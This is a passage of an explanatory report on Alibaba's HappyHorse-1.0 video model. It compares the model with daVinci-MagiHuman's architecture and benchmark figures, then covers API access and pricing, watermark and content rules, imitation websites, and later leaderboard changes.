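| Separate settings for text, picture and sound in the first and last four layers only | Hedra |
| 8 denoising steps | Segmind |
| Speech in Mandarin, Cantonese, English, Japanese, Korean, German and French | fal |
| 5 seconds of 1080p video in 38.4 seconds on one H100 | fal (as about 38 seconds) |
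| 5 seconds of 256p video in 2 seconds | fal |
| 14.60% of words wrong in a speech test | Segmind (as about 14.6%) |

The last row is the most revealing, because two models could have the same number of layers by coincidence but are unlikely to have the same error rate in a speech test. Segmind also called 14.6% the lowest rate of any production video model, but Sand.ai and SII-GAIR had compared daVinci with only two other models, both open.

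The source of the figures is also doubtful. fal's *HappyHorse-1.0 The Top Ranked AI Video Model* (2026) attributes them to "the team's own sites" and adds that nobody has independently verified them. But the HappyHorse team said on 10 April that it had no website, so fal probably took the figures from unofficial ones. fal's page also describes Alibaba's authorship as unverified in one place and as established in another, probably because some of the text was written before Alibaba came forward.

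fal became an official partner for the API, so Alibaba could have given it the correct specifications. If it had, fal would have had no reason to keep calling them unverified. On another question, fal was definite: "we can confirm that HappyHorse-1.0 will be closed source". The press release was less careful than the page. It stated the 40-layer design as fact and attributed only the 38 seconds to the team.

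The claim that HappyHorse is open probably has the same origin. ABNewswire's *HappyHorse-1.0 Crowned #1 Open Source AI Video Generator* (2026), a press release from 9 April, promised the model's weights, distilled models, super-resolution modules and inference code. Sand.ai and SII-GAIR had released almost the same package for daVinci two weeks earlier. Hedra still describes HappyHorse as open source under the Apache 2.0 licence. fal is the better source here because it sells access to the model as Alibaba's partner.

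HappyHorse's size, number of layers and number of denoising steps are therefore unknown. The daVinci paper is still useful as a detailed public example of joint audio-video generation, the general approach that 允中 attributed to HappyHorse.

### How daVinci-MagiHuman makes a clip

First, an encoder compresses video into latents, much smaller grids of numbers that preserve most of what is visible. Five seconds of 1080p video at 24 frames per second contain about 249 million pixels, far too many for a network to process individually. If an encoder shrinks the width and height by a factor of 16 and merges every four frames, for example, each position in the grid represents 1,024 pixels and the clip needs about 243,000 positions. daVinci uses the encoder from Wan 2.2, one of Alibaba's open models.

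To make a clip, daVinci starts with random noise in place of the video and audio latents. It divides this noise into tokens and puts them in one sequence with the tokens of the prompt. If the user supplies a starting image, its latents go into the sequence as well. The network then removes some of the noise from picture and sound together, and repeats this until both are clean.

Inside the network, the tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each token takes in a weighted mix of information from all the tokens in the sequence:

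output of token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight token i gives it. Each token's weights add up to 1. If a cup hits the floor, an audio token for that moment might put a weight of 0.6 on the video tokens that show the cup, 0.3 on the audio just before and after, and 0.1 on the word "shatters" in the prompt. Video tokens also put weight on audio tokens, so the picture can adjust to the sound. When a developer adds sound to a finished silent clip, the sound can't affect the picture.

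The network computes these weights and values with learned matrices called projections. In the first four and last four of daVinci's 40 layers, text, video and audio have their own projections, because a patch of picture and a fraction of a second of sound are very different kinds of data. In the middle 32 layers, all three share parameters. Sand.ai and SII-GAIR call this a sandwich layout.

Most diffusion transformers receive a number at each step that shows how much noise remains. daVinci omits this input and infers the noise level from the noisy latents, which makes the network slightly simpler.

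Each layer has several attention heads, which apply self-attention in parallel and can learn to look for different things. daVinci adds a gate to each head to control how much of its output passes on:

gated output = σ(g) × output

The sigmoid function σ turns the learned value g into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the output passes through. About 95% passes when g is 3, half when g is 0, and about 5% when g is −3. Sand.ai and SII-GAIR added the gates mainly to keep training numerically stable. The idea came from language-model work by Alibaba's Qwen team, so daVinci uses at least two ideas or components from Alibaba.

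### Fewer steps and a small first picture

Diffusion models are slow because they run the whole network many times. Segmind says video models typically take 25 to 50 steps. Many models also use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. It then exaggerates the difference between the two results so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. With guidance, a clip typically takes 50 to 100 runs.

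Sand.ai and SII-GAIR reduced this to 8 runs through distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slow "teacher". Their method, DMD-2, trains the student to match the overall range of the teacher's clips, not to reproduce particular ones. The student needs 8 steps and no guidance, so it runs the network one-sixth to one-twelfth as often as a typical model.

fal's press release describes HappyHorse as generating picture and sound "in a single forward pass". If the model really took 8 steps, it would need eight passes. The phrase makes sense only as a loose way of saying that each pass handles both picture and sound.

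daVinci's other large saving in computation comes from first generating every clip at 256p, where the picture is 256 pixels high. A 1080p picture of the same shape has about 18 times as many pixels and needs about 18 times as many tokens. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so its computation would grow more than 300-fold.

A second stage then raises the video's resolution. It interpolates the latents to the larger size, adds some new noise and removes it in five more steps, using a version of the network trained for this purpose. At 1080p, many of the layers compare each token only with those near it. This stage also receives the soundtrack but does not change it. A mouth in a 256p picture may be only a few pixels wide, so the sound helps the model draw lips that match the words.

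Finally, a decoder turns the latents back into pixels. The original Wan 2.2 decoder was slow, so Sand.ai and SII-GAIR replaced it with a lighter one. They also wrote a compiler that combines many small operations on the chip, for a further speedup of about 1.2 times.

Their timings for a five-second clip on one H100 show where the 38 seconds come from.

| Resolution | First version at 256p | Super-resolution | Decoding | Total |
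|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256p | 1.6 s | – | 0.4 s | 2.0 s |
| 540p | 1.6 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s | 8.0 s |
| 1080p | 1.6 s | 31.0 s | 5.8 s | 38.4 s |

Super-resolution takes about 80% of the generation time at 1080p. The model determines what happens in the clip and makes the sound in the first 1.6 seconds of generation, so a user could generate several quick drafts at 256p and enlarge only the best one.

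### Separate streams for picture and sound

A two-stream model can also generate picture and sound jointly. Picture and sound pass through partly separate networks, each with its own parameters. Extra modules carry information between the streams, often through cross-attention, which updates the tokens of one stream with information from the other. The model denoises both streams at the same time, so picture and sound can still influence each other. Designs vary enough that *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy.

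*DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) describes a two-stream model with 7 billion parameters, about half as many as daVinci. The model starts from a text prompt and a first frame, and a separate refiner raises the result to 2K resolution. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own output, the developers sent feedback about the picture to the video stream and feedback about the sound to the audio stream. Correcting a muffled voice then does not have to change the part of the network that draws faces. It is harder to keep such corrections separate in a model with fully shared layers.

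Sand.ai and SII-GAIR argue for a single stream mainly on engineering grounds. Two connected streams of different sizes produce irregular calculations that are harder to run efficiently on a chip. One stack of similar layers is easier to speed up, and developers can reuse tools made for language models.

The daVinci paper compares its model with Ovi 1.1 and LTX 2.3, which process picture and sound along separate paths. An automatic evaluator, VideoScore2, rated the pictures, and speech-recognition software transcribed the voices so that wrong words could be counted.

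| Model | Visual quality | Match with prompt | Physical consistency | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 4.80 | 4.18 | 4.52 | 14.60% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.76 | 4.12 | 4.56 | 19.23% |
| Ovi 1.1 | 4.73 | 4.10 | 4.41 | 40.45% |

The picture scores are very close, with LTX 2.3 slightly ahead on physical consistency. daVinci was clearly better on speech. But these results do not show that one stream is better than two, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. To test the design, someone would have to train both kinds of network on the same data with the same computing budget.

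允中's description of HappyHorse fits either design. Joint generation alone cannot explain why HappyHorse ranked above Seedance 2.0, because Seedance also generates picture and sound together, and HappyHorse's large lead was on the boards where voters heard no sound.

### Testing whether the two models are the same

If HappyHorse were daVinci under another name, both should beat LTX 2.3, an opponent they share, by about the same margin. Sand.ai and SII-GAIR had ten people each judge 200 pairs of clips, half comparing daVinci with LTX 2.3 and half comparing it with Ovi 1.1. The raters considered picture, sound and how well the two matched, and could declare a tie.

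| Opponent | daVinci preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovi 1.1 | 80.0% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| LTX 2.3 | 60.9% | 17.2% | 21.9% |

The inverse of the Elo formula converts a vote share p into a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. The formula has no term for ties, so the result depends on how ties are counted.

| Treatment of ties against LTX 2.3 | daVinci's share | Implied gap |
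|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 69.5% | 143 points |
| Left out | 73.6% | 178 points |
| All counted as wins for daVinci | 78.1% | 221 points |

On Artificial Analysis's board for text-to-video with sound, HappyHorse led LTX 2.3 by about 235 to 253 points, equivalent to winning 79% to 81% of votes. That is a larger lead than daVinci's under any treatment of ties, even the last, unrealistically generous one. If ties count as half a win, the two leads differ by 92 to 110 points. If both results were on the same scale, HappyHorse would win about 63% to 65% of votes against daVinci.

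They are not on the same scale, though. With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone could put the 143-point gap anywhere between about 123 and 165 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because only ten people cast the votes. Sand.ai and SII-GAIR ran the test on their own model and did not describe the raters' background. Artificial Analysis used different voters, who had to choose one of the two clips.

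The prompts also differed. daVinci is strongest at showing people, especially people speaking. If the ten raters saw mostly such clips, its lead over LTX 2.3 would probably shrink on a broader set of prompts, putting it even further behind HappyHorse. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't list the prompts for this test.

The LTX 2.3 tested in the paper may also differ from the one in the Video Arena. Developers often offer a faster version and a better one under the same version number, and a host can choose different settings. If the Video Arena used a weaker version than the paper did, HappyHorse's lead would look too large. It is also unclear from the paper whether the raters saw daVinci's original version or the distilled one.

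The comparison is moderate evidence that Alibaba did not simply enter the public version of daVinci in the arena. It is not evidence against an improved version, because further training could easily raise a model's score by 100 points. Utopai Studios later built a highly ranked model by further training MiniMax H3.

The speech test is better evidence on that point. Further training could leave daVinci's size, number of layers and speed unchanged, but it would almost certainly change its 14.6% error rate. Whoever first reported that figure for HappyHorse probably copied it without running the test.

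HappyHorse can also edit video and use up to nine reference images, functions that the paper does not describe for daVinci. A developer could add them to a single-stream model by putting the reference images or the original video into the sequence as extra tokens and training the model to use them. The added functions therefore show that Alibaba did substantial work of its own, but they don't show what it started from.

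The speed of Alibaba's service is another possible clue. Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse text-to-video API reference* (2026) gives the usual time for a clip as one to five minutes, and the instructions for each function include a sample job with its start and end times.

| Sample job | Video produced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, 20 April | 5 seconds at 720p | 80 seconds |
| Reference-to-video, 25 April | 5 seconds at 720p | 40 seconds |
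| Editing, 26 April | 6.6 seconds at 720p | 59 seconds |

All three jobs took longer at 720p than daVinci took to make five seconds of video at 1080p. Segmind reports that a five-second HappyHorse clip takes 80 to 160 seconds on its service, depending on resolution. These times may include safety checks and file transfers, and the chips may differ, so HappyHorse is not necessarily the slower network. For customers, a minute or more per clip is still a safer estimate than the 38 seconds in fal's press release.

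HappyHorse is therefore most likely a separate model. A shared origin is possible, but Sand.ai and SII-GAIR released daVinci only two weeks before HappyHorse's debut, which is very little time to improve a model that much and add new functions. A shared origin would be plausible only if Alibaba had earlier access to daVinci, and there is no evidence that it did.

Neither Alibaba nor Sand.ai appears to have commented publicly on the match. Outsiders cannot inspect HappyHorse's weights, but they can run daVinci and buy clips from HappyHorse. They could give both models the same prompts and ask the same people to judge the results with the sound on. That would measure the gap between the two models without relying on LTX 2.3.

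## How developers got access, and at what price

Developers could pay to generate clips with HappyHorse-1.0 starting on 27 April 2026, twenty days after it took first place. Alibaba opened a limited test on its own cloud platform that day, while the hosting company fal offered the model to anyone with an account.

### The launch and its conflicting dates

Alibaba announced the test on 20 April, a week ahead. Invited companies would try the API on its cloud platform, called Bailian in China and Model Studio elsewhere, and a commercial launch would follow in May, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba to open AI video model HappyHorse for testing on Apr 27* (2026). ByteDance had fully opened its Seedance 2.0 API worldwide the week before.

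ChannelX's *Alibaba HappyHorse AI video generation and editing* (2026) lists two other ways to use the model: an official HappyHorse website, and Alibaba's Qwen app for individual users. 允中 reported that Wukong, Alibaba's AI work platform for companies, added HappyHorse on 27 April and invited online shops and design firms to try it. A shop employee could describe a product's selling points in one sentence and get a promotional clip.

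It is unclear how limited the test was. CnTechPost mentioned only invited companies. ChannelX called the test a limited beta but described access for creators and business customers worldwide.

Sources also give different launch dates. In a post from 17 April, fal (2026) promised to start at 9 p.m. Pacific time on 26 April, which was around noon on 27 April in Beijing, so both dates refer to the same moment. Atlas Cloud, an AI model reseller, wrote before the launch in *HappyHorse-1.0 Takes First Place, API Coming Soon* that it expected the API on 30 April, three days after the actual launch.

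fal calls itself an official API partner, and its press release, fal's *Happy Horse, a new state of the art video model* (2026), puts it "among the first official API providers". Alibaba does not appear to have named fal, or any other outside seller, in its own announcements. The routes it named were all its own products. But fal published the correct launch time three days before Alibaba announced the date, so it had probably been in contact with the company.

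fal may have corrected the press release on 29 April. The evidence is poor, since it comes from machine-written stock pages such as *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (BABA) Launches Industry-Leading HappyHorse-1.0 AI Video Model* (2026). According to that page, the new version clarified that Alibaba owned the model and that its Token Hub group had developed it. The original release had already credited Alibaba and Token Hub, though it also named the Future Life Lab. If there was a correction, it may have concerned only the name of the team.

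### Four ways to make a clip

HappyHorse-1.0 performs four tasks, and fal gives each one its own endpoint, the address where software sends requests. On Alibaba Cloud, developers instead choose the task by including a model name in the request, such as "happyhorse-1.0-t2v" for text-to-video.

| Task | What the user supplies | Length of clip | Shape of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | A prompt | 3–15 seconds | 16:9, 9:16, 1:1, 4:3 or 3:4 |
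| Image-to-video | A starting image, with or without a prompt | 3–15 seconds | Same as the starting image |
| Reference-to-video | A prompt and one to nine reference images | 3–15 seconds | 16:9, 9:16, 1:1, 4:3 or 3:4 |
| Video editing | A video, an instruction and up to five reference images | – | – |

Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse image-to-video (first frame) API reference* (2026) lists the prompt as optional for image-to-video. The user cannot choose the clip's proportions in this mode because they follow those of the starting image, according to Qwen Cloud, another of Alibaba's developer platforms. A shop with square product photographs would therefore have to crop or extend them before making an upright video for phones.

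A developer who sends Alibaba Cloud only a text prompt gets a five-second widescreen clip at 1080p, with the word "HappyHorse" in the lower right corner. Developers can choose 720p instead, and can remove the word by setting the watermark option to "false".

Prompts can be in Chinese or English and up to 2,500 characters long. Alibaba Cloud cuts off anything beyond that, so a longer prompt that describes several shots in order could lose the last one. Speech in the videos can be in any of seven languages, according to fal, so an English prompt might ask for a character who speaks Korean.

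The user can also set a seed, any whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647. Reusing a seed should make a second attempt more like the first, but Alibaba Cloud warns that it does not guarantee an identical clip. Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V* labels a fixed-seed example "Reproducible Output", a stronger claim than Alibaba makes.

### One request, from prompt to file

A clip takes minutes to make, which is too long for software to keep a connection open. Alibaba Cloud therefore has the developer's software submit a task and request the result later.

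Before the first step, the developer needs an API key, a secret code that identifies the account. Alibaba Cloud has separate API addresses for Singapore and Beijing, and the key must come from the same region as the address.

The prompt in Alibaba Cloud's example describes a miniature city of cardboard and bottle caps that comes to life at night, with a cardboard train passing through. The software sends this prompt with the model's name and three settings: 720p, widescreen and five seconds. The request must also include a line specifying asynchronous processing, which means the software collects the result later. Alibaba Cloud rejects requests without that line.

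The server immediately returns a task ID and the status "PENDING". The software then uses the ID to check the job about every 15 seconds. The status changes to "RUNNING" and finally to "SUCCEEDED" or "FAILED". Alibaba Cloud asks developers not to resubmit the task in the meantime, because that would start a second job.

The cardboard city video took about 80 seconds. Software that checked every 15 seconds would have received the finished result on its sixth check, 90 seconds after submitting the task.

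The result includes a link to an MP4 file. Alibaba Cloud deletes the file after 24 hours, when the task ID also expires. A developer who doesn't download the clip in time has to pay for a new one, which may look different even with the same seed.

The result also shows how many seconds the customer pays for. Alibaba Cloud counts the lengths of any input video and the output separately, and bills by the total video duration. The cardboard city had no input video, so the total was five seconds. If the total for an editing job includes both, a customer who edits a six-second video would pay for twelve seconds. One short test would show the billed duration before a customer edits a lot of footage.

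### What the other sellers add

A company that already uses Alibaba Cloud has little reason to buy HappyHorse elsewhere, but a reseller can save others work. fal sells access to more than 600 models with one key and one bill, so a developer who already uses it for Kling or Seedance can try HappyHorse by changing a few lines of code. The developer sends one command, and fal's code checks the queue and returns the finished clip.

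fal advertises very fast generation, but it may not run HappyHorse on its own machines. fal also states that the model "will not be licensable", and without a licence it would have to pass each request on to Alibaba. In its post of 17 April, fal was still evaluating whether its usual speed improvements would apply to the model.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, labels HappyHorse "Proxied", meaning that Cloudflare's gateway passes requests to a model that runs elsewhere. The sample replies also contain the abbreviation BYOK, for "bring your own key", an arrangement in which the customer has an account with the model's provider but sends requests through Cloudflare. A company can then record and control its requests to many models in one place. Cloudflare shows the price only to customers who log in.

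Cloudflare's exact launch date is unknown, but copies of its listings *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V (Alibaba)* and *HappyHorse 1.0 I2V* date from 28 April, so both were online within a day of Alibaba's launch.

Pixazo, an AI marketplace run by the software company Appy Pie, followed on 29 April. Its API can use a webhook, a message that Pixazo's server sends to the customer's server when a job is done, so the customer's software does not need to keep checking. This makes little difference for a single clip, but an online shop that orders thousands of product videos would otherwise send many thousands of status requests.

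Pixazo (2026) advertised four versions of HappyHorse, which differ from Alibaba's four tasks. They leave out reference-to-video and add "Lip Sync", which matches a face's movements to audio. Pixazo may have built Lip Sync on top of one of Alibaba's four tasks or used another model for it. Sellers use the name HappyHorse for slightly different packages, so a customer who needs a particular function can check the list of inputs.

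Other resellers compete on price. APIYI (2026) offered HappyHorse in July for 98% of the official price, or about 81% for customers who used its prepayment bonuses. It passes requests to Alibaba's interface, which HappyHorse shares with the Wan models, so code written for Wan works with HappyHorse once the developer changes the model name. By July, HappyHorse 1.1 had replaced version 1.0 for reference-to-video on APIYI, while video editing still used 1.0.

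### What a clip cost

fal launched HappyHorse-1.0 at $0.14 per second for 720p and $0.28 for 1080p, with no subscription. A ten-second clip therefore cost $1.40 or $2.80. Segmind's *HappyHorse 1.0* lists higher prices of $0.2002 and $0.3432 per second, or about $2.00 and $3.43 for ten seconds. Sound is included.

fal's prices for older models give an idea of where HappyHorse stood in April. Its post of 17 April listed MiniMax's Hailuo-02 Pro at $0.08 per second for 1080p, Google's Veo 3 at $0.40 with sound, and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at $0.50 for 1080p. A developer who left Sora 2 Pro before its API closed could therefore switch to HappyHorse and pay 44% less per second.

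Artificial Analysis publishes prices for one minute of video on each maker's own API. The table shows its prices from 24 August and the equivalent price for a ten-second clip.

| Model | Price per minute | Ten-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 720p | $9.07 | $1.51 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | $13.20 | $2.20 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | $20.16 | $3.36 |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $4.00 |

HappyHorse was about a third cheaper than Kling 3.0 Pro and 45% cheaper than Veo 3.1. It even cost less than the 720p version of Kling 3.0, at $15.60 per minute. But it cost 46% more than Seedance 2.0, its closest rival in April.

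HappyHorse and Seedance seem to have cost about the same at the same resolution. Artificial Analysis describes its prices as the cost of 1080p video, but its Seedance entry is for a 720p model. HappyHorse customers paid more in that comparison but got a picture with 2.25 times as many pixels. At 720p, HappyHorse cost $8.40 per minute on fal in April, slightly less than Seedance cost in August. CnTechPost put Seedance's April price at 1 yuan per second, or about $8.80 per minute.

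Alibaba's August price for 1080p was $0.22 per second, lower than fal's launch price of $0.28. Fal may have added a markup of about 27%, or Alibaba may have lowered its price since April. Alibaba charged $0.165 per second for the newer HappyHorse 1.1, a quarter less than for version 1.0.

These prices are for all the clips a customer makes, including the ones that turn out badly. If a task fails for technical reasons, APIYI does not charge for it, and Alibaba Cloud counts only successful results. But a clip in which an actor grows a sixth finger is a successful result. The average cost of a usable clip is

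cost per usable clip = price per clip / share of clips that are usable

If 80% of HappyHorse's ten-second clips are usable, each usable clip costs $2.75 on average. At 50%, the average rises to $4.40, which is more than the price of a single Veo 3.1 clip.

By the same formula, HappyHorse, the more expensive model at the August prices, would need to produce usable clips 1.46 times as often as Seedance to cost the same per usable clip. If 60% of Seedance's clips were usable, HappyHorse would need 87%. If more than 69% of Seedance's were usable, HappyHorse would cost more per usable clip even if all of its clips were usable. Arena scores don't measure how often a model's clips are usable for a particular company, so a company would have to try both models on its own prompts and count.

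Against Veo 3.1 the calculation favours HappyHorse. It would be cheaper per usable clip as long as it succeeded at least 55% as often.

### Real people, copyrighted characters and labels

Seedance 2.0's clips of Tom Cruise and Marvel heroes had led to legal threats two months before HappyHorse's launch, so customers had reason to ask what Alibaba's model would allow. Alibaba Cloud's text-to-video instructions specify lengths, aspect ratios and file formats but give no rules on real people or copyrighted characters. Providers often put such rules in their general terms, and Cloudflare's listing links to separate terms and a licence.

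The question matters most for reference-to-video, which could put a celebrity, or someone's former partner, into a scene that never happened. ByteDance blocked images of real faces when it added Seedance to CapCut. There is no sign of an equally explicit public rule for HappyHorse-1.0 at launch, though Alibaba may have filtered requests without describing the filter.

fal promises customers "full commercial rights for all generated outputs". This is useful to a company that wants to put a clip in an advertisement, since it means that fal will not object or ask for a further fee. It cannot give the customer rights that belong to somebody else, such as a film studio or an actor.

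The only label in Alibaba Cloud's instructions is a visible "HappyHorse" watermark. It is on by default, but any developer can turn it off, as they can on Cloudflare and Pixazo. Viewers who have never heard of HappyHorse may take the watermark for the name of a film company. The instructions do not mention an invisible watermark, like the one ByteDance adds in CapCut, which would let software recognize a clip even if the visible one had been turned off or cropped out.

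### The open model that never came

Many websites and press releases in April promised that anyone would be able to download and run HappyHorse-1.0. Atlas Cloud wrote that the model was "set to be fully open-source" and would be the first open model to generate picture and sound together. The second claim was wrong, because the open model daVinci-MagiHuman had done this since March.

A few people were more careful. A paid press release of 14 April, EIN Presswire's *Happy Horse 1.0 is rumored to be coming to fal* (2026), noted that the sites promising an open model were not official and that Alibaba had not commented. It suggested that the model would be closed. Three days later, fal still wrote that the team had announced an open release, but noted that nobody had published weights or a licence. By the launch, fal was saying that the model would be closed.

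Alibaba does not appear to have published the weights since then. In its August table, Artificial Analysis labeled models such as MiniMax H3 and LTX-2.3 "Open Weights", but not HappyHorse-1.0. There is no evidence that Alibaba promised to release the weights.

The main disadvantage of a closed model for customers is that they can use it only while someone sells it. Runware's *HappyHorse-1.0* now marks the model as deprecated, meaning that the reseller plans to switch it off, and tells users to move to Wan3.0. A studio halfway through a series would have to find another seller or switch models and risk changing how its characters look. With an open model, the studio could keep running the old version on its own or rented machines.

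### Imitation websites

Before the launch, people who searched for HappyHorse found several websites that looked official. On 10 April, Alibaba had said such sites were not its own.

At least one unofficial site charged money. For *How to use HappyHorse-1.0 in 2026?* (2026), fal tried happyhorse.app and paid about $4 in credits for a five-second clip with sound. fal warned that the site had no connection with HappyHorse's developers and that it could not confirm which model had made the clip. There was no public API at the time, so the site would have needed private access to Alibaba's closed test to deliver the real model. It could more easily have used a different model and labeled the result HappyHorse. fal later charged $1.40 for a genuine five-second clip at 1080p, about a third as much.

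Alibaba had an official website by the time of the launch, which made imitations harder to recognize because a site claiming to be official was no longer necessarily fake. When Alibaba announced a film competition in June, Caijing's *HappyHorse 1.1上线，阿里携百万商单同步启动“HorsePower · AI影像大赛* (2026) listed happyhorse.cn as the official site and the place for entrants to submit their films.

Researchers may have confused the sites too. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (Xiao, Dai et al., 2026), a paper from Alibaba's competitor JD, cites a page on happy-horse.ai, accessed on 28 July, as its source for HappyHorse 1.0 and gives the page's author as the "Alibaba ATH Team". The address differs from the one in Caijing, and nothing from Alibaba links the company to it. Alibaba could have a second site for users outside China, but happy-horse.ai is more likely one of the unofficial sites. The mistake, if it is one, does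 not affect the paper's results, because the paper mentions HappyHorse only as an example of a video editor and does not test it. Alibaba Cloud's instructions are a more reliable source for HappyHorse's specifications.

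## How the ranking changed after the public release

When HappyHorse-1.0's API opened on 27 April, the model was first in text-to-video without sound, and it still was in mid-June. It did much worse in image-to-video. With sound, it fell from second in April to ninth in August and twelfth in October. Newer models account for part of that fall, but HappyHorse also lost ground to older models that it had matched or beaten in April.

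### Scores from May to October

| Date | Board | HappyHorse-1.0 | Seedance 2.0 | HappyHorse's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Text-to-video, silent | 1,368 (1st) | 1,271 | 97 |
| 16 June | Text-to-video, silent | 1,357 (1st) | 1,273 | 84 |
| 16 June | Text-to-video, with sound | 1,211 (level for 1st) | 1,211 | 0 |
| 24 August | Image-to-video, silent | not in the top five | 1,337 | – |
| 24 August | Image-to-video, with sound | 1,084 (9th) | 1,191 | −107 |
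| 26 October | Image-to-video, with sound | 1,042 (12th) | 1,121 | −79 |

The May scores come from *Where models stand*, a page where the AI company Reka tracks other companies' models. Reka still described HappyHorse as having no public API, so the scores may be slightly older than the page. The other rows come from Artificial Analysis' own boards. The October board uses a different anchor, so its leads can be compared with August's but its scores cannot. HappyHorse's most recent dated text-to-video scores are from June.

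HappyHorse's lead in text-to-video without sound was already shrinking by then. Its score fell from 1,389 points in late April to 1,357 in mid-June, while Seedance 2.0's hardly moved. All of the top five models in June dated from April or earlier, so no strong new competitor had arrived. The later votes must therefore have been less favourable to HappyHorse than the early ones. In mid-April it had 1,387 points from about 13,500 votes. If it had twice as many votes by June, the second half alone would have given it roughly 1,327 points.

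The exact rank in August means little. At another moment on 24 August, Artificial Analysis listed HappyHorse-1.0 seventh instead of ninth, with 1,085 points. It was level with SkyReels V4, Wan 2.7 and Veo 3.1, and all four had a rank range of 7 to 10. The drop in its score since April is much larger than these differences. HappyHorse had 1,161 points when it first appeared on this board, 77 more than in August.

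### How much newer models explain

A new model moves every lower-scoring model down one place, but their scores don't necessarily fall. If HappyHorse and Seedance keep winning the same share of votes against each other and against every other model, the gap between their scores stays the same.

In image-to-video with sound, HappyHorse was never more than 14 points behind Seedance on the dates recorded in April, but it was 107 points behind in August. Its expected share of votes against Seedance fell from about half to 35%.

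If HappyHorse had still been 14 points behind Seedance in August, as it was in April, it would have had 1,177 points and ranked fourth. Ahead of it would have been Seedance and two models released after April, Google's Gemini Omni Flash and the Chinese company MiniMax's H3. The newcomers therefore explain the fall from second place to fourth, and the lost points explain the other five places. For example, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 came out in May and ranked fourth in August with 1,111 points, which would have been too few to pass HappyHorse at 1,177.

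Newer models could have lowered HappyHorse's score if it did unusually badly against them, but the effect would have to be very large. If half of HappyHorse's votes were against newer models, it would need to perform about 190 points worse against them than against older ones for its score to fall this much. It would then win only about a quarter of its votes against Gemini Omni Flash, while its April score predicts nearly half.

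The silent image-to-video board is better evidence, because two older models seem to have changed places there. Around 9 April, HappyHorse had 1,402 points and xAI's Grok Imagine Video had 1,331, according to WaveSpeedAI. In August, Artificial Analysis listed the same Grok model fifth with 1,325 points, and HappyHorse was not in the top five. HappyHorse may have been missing from the board, as it was on 10 April. If it was still listed, it had gone from 71 points ahead of Grok to level or behind, and had lost about 90 points since mid-April, while Grok had lost almost none.

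On Arena, the rival leaderboard, newer models seem to explain nearly all of HappyHorse's fall. It had 1,435 points there on 12 May, close behind Seedance. Around September, a text-to-video model from Alibaba-ATH had 1,427 points (±13) and ranked tenth, below newer models from Google, Black Forest Labs, Meta and others. That model could be HappyHorse-1.0 or the later version 1.1. If it was 1.0, it fell eight places while its score stayed the same within the margin of error.

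Even so, HappyHorse probably lost some ground to Seedance on Arena too. The ByteDance model with the most votes, probably Seedance 2.0, had 1,479 points, compared with 1,457 in May. If so, Seedance's lead over HappyHorse grew from 22 points to 52. That 30-point change is about a third of the change on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board, though the task was different.

One of the newcomers was MAGI-2 Preview from Sand.ai, the Beijing startup that many people had wrongly credited with HappyHorse in April. In August the model, which anyone could download, ranked sixth in image-to-video with sound, 16 points above HappyHorse-1.0.

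### The new anchor, and changes in voters and prompts

A change of anchor leaves the gaps between models unchanged, so it cannot explain the August fall, but it does explain the drop from 1,084 points in August to 1,042 in October. By October, Artificial Analysis had set Kling 3.0 at 1,000 points instead of 1,072, which alone would have put HappyHorse at 1,012. HappyHorse scored 30 points more than that, so it had gained on Kling. PixVerse V6 and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 gained about as much, which suggests that the gain had more to do with Kling, or with how Artificial Analysis counted votes, than with HappyHorse.

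HappyHorse fell from ninth to twelfth in the same period because of the newer models. In October, six models that were not on the August board ranked above it, and three of the eight that had ranked above it in August were gone. Seedance 2.0 was the only model released before HappyHorse that still ranked higher.

A change in voters or prompts could alter the gap between two models, unlike a change of anchor. By October, Artificial Analysis counted only its private evaluators' votes on the boards with sound. These screened evaluators also clearly preferred Seedance, which still led HappyHorse by 79 points. If April's votes came mainly from the public, different tastes could explain part of the change between April and October. But HappyHorse had already fallen by August, when the board still credited "blind user votes".

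Artificial Analysis does not appear to have announced a new set of image-to-video prompts between April and August. On 26 October, it described the new set for version 2.1 as "coming soon". It may have replaced individual prompts earlier, but the replacements would have had to change the set a great deal to explain HappyHorse's fall against Seedance after late April. In the earlier example of a model that is better at portraits, cutting portraits from 60% to 20% of the prompts would lower its score relative to its rival by about 42 points, less than half of what HappyHorse lost.

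### Did Alibaba sell the version that voters saw?

Artificial Analysis based HappyHorse's April scores on clips from a version that was not yet on sale. Alibaba may have changed the model before opening the API, or run it with settings that use less compute, such as fewer denoising steps. The public version could then produce worse clips under the same name.

Under its December methodology for text-to-video, Artificial Analysis drops votes on a model's old clips when the model changes hosts. If Artificial Analysis switched HappyHorse from Alibaba's private test to the public API and applied this rule, the model's score would have come only from the new clips. But the rule may not have existed in the summer, and the image-to-video rules do not include it.

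There is weak evidence that Artificial Analysis switched to the public API. On 16 June, seven weeks after the API opened, it still listed HappyHorse's price as "Coming soon". By 24 August it listed a price of $13.20 per minute. It may have started using the public API between those dates, which would fit the timing of the fall, or it may just have added a price it had not yet looked up. Seedance 2.0 went from "No API available" to a listed price in the same period, and its scores did not fall sharply.

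It is also unclear from the vote counts whether Artificial Analysis threw out the April votes. In August, HappyHorse-1.0 had 8,350 votes in image-to-video with sound, fewer than the 10,962 for version 1.1, which came out in late June. Discarding the April votes would explain why the older model had fewer, but Artificial Analysis also doesn't show all models equally often. Wan 2.7, which also came out in April, had only 5,124.

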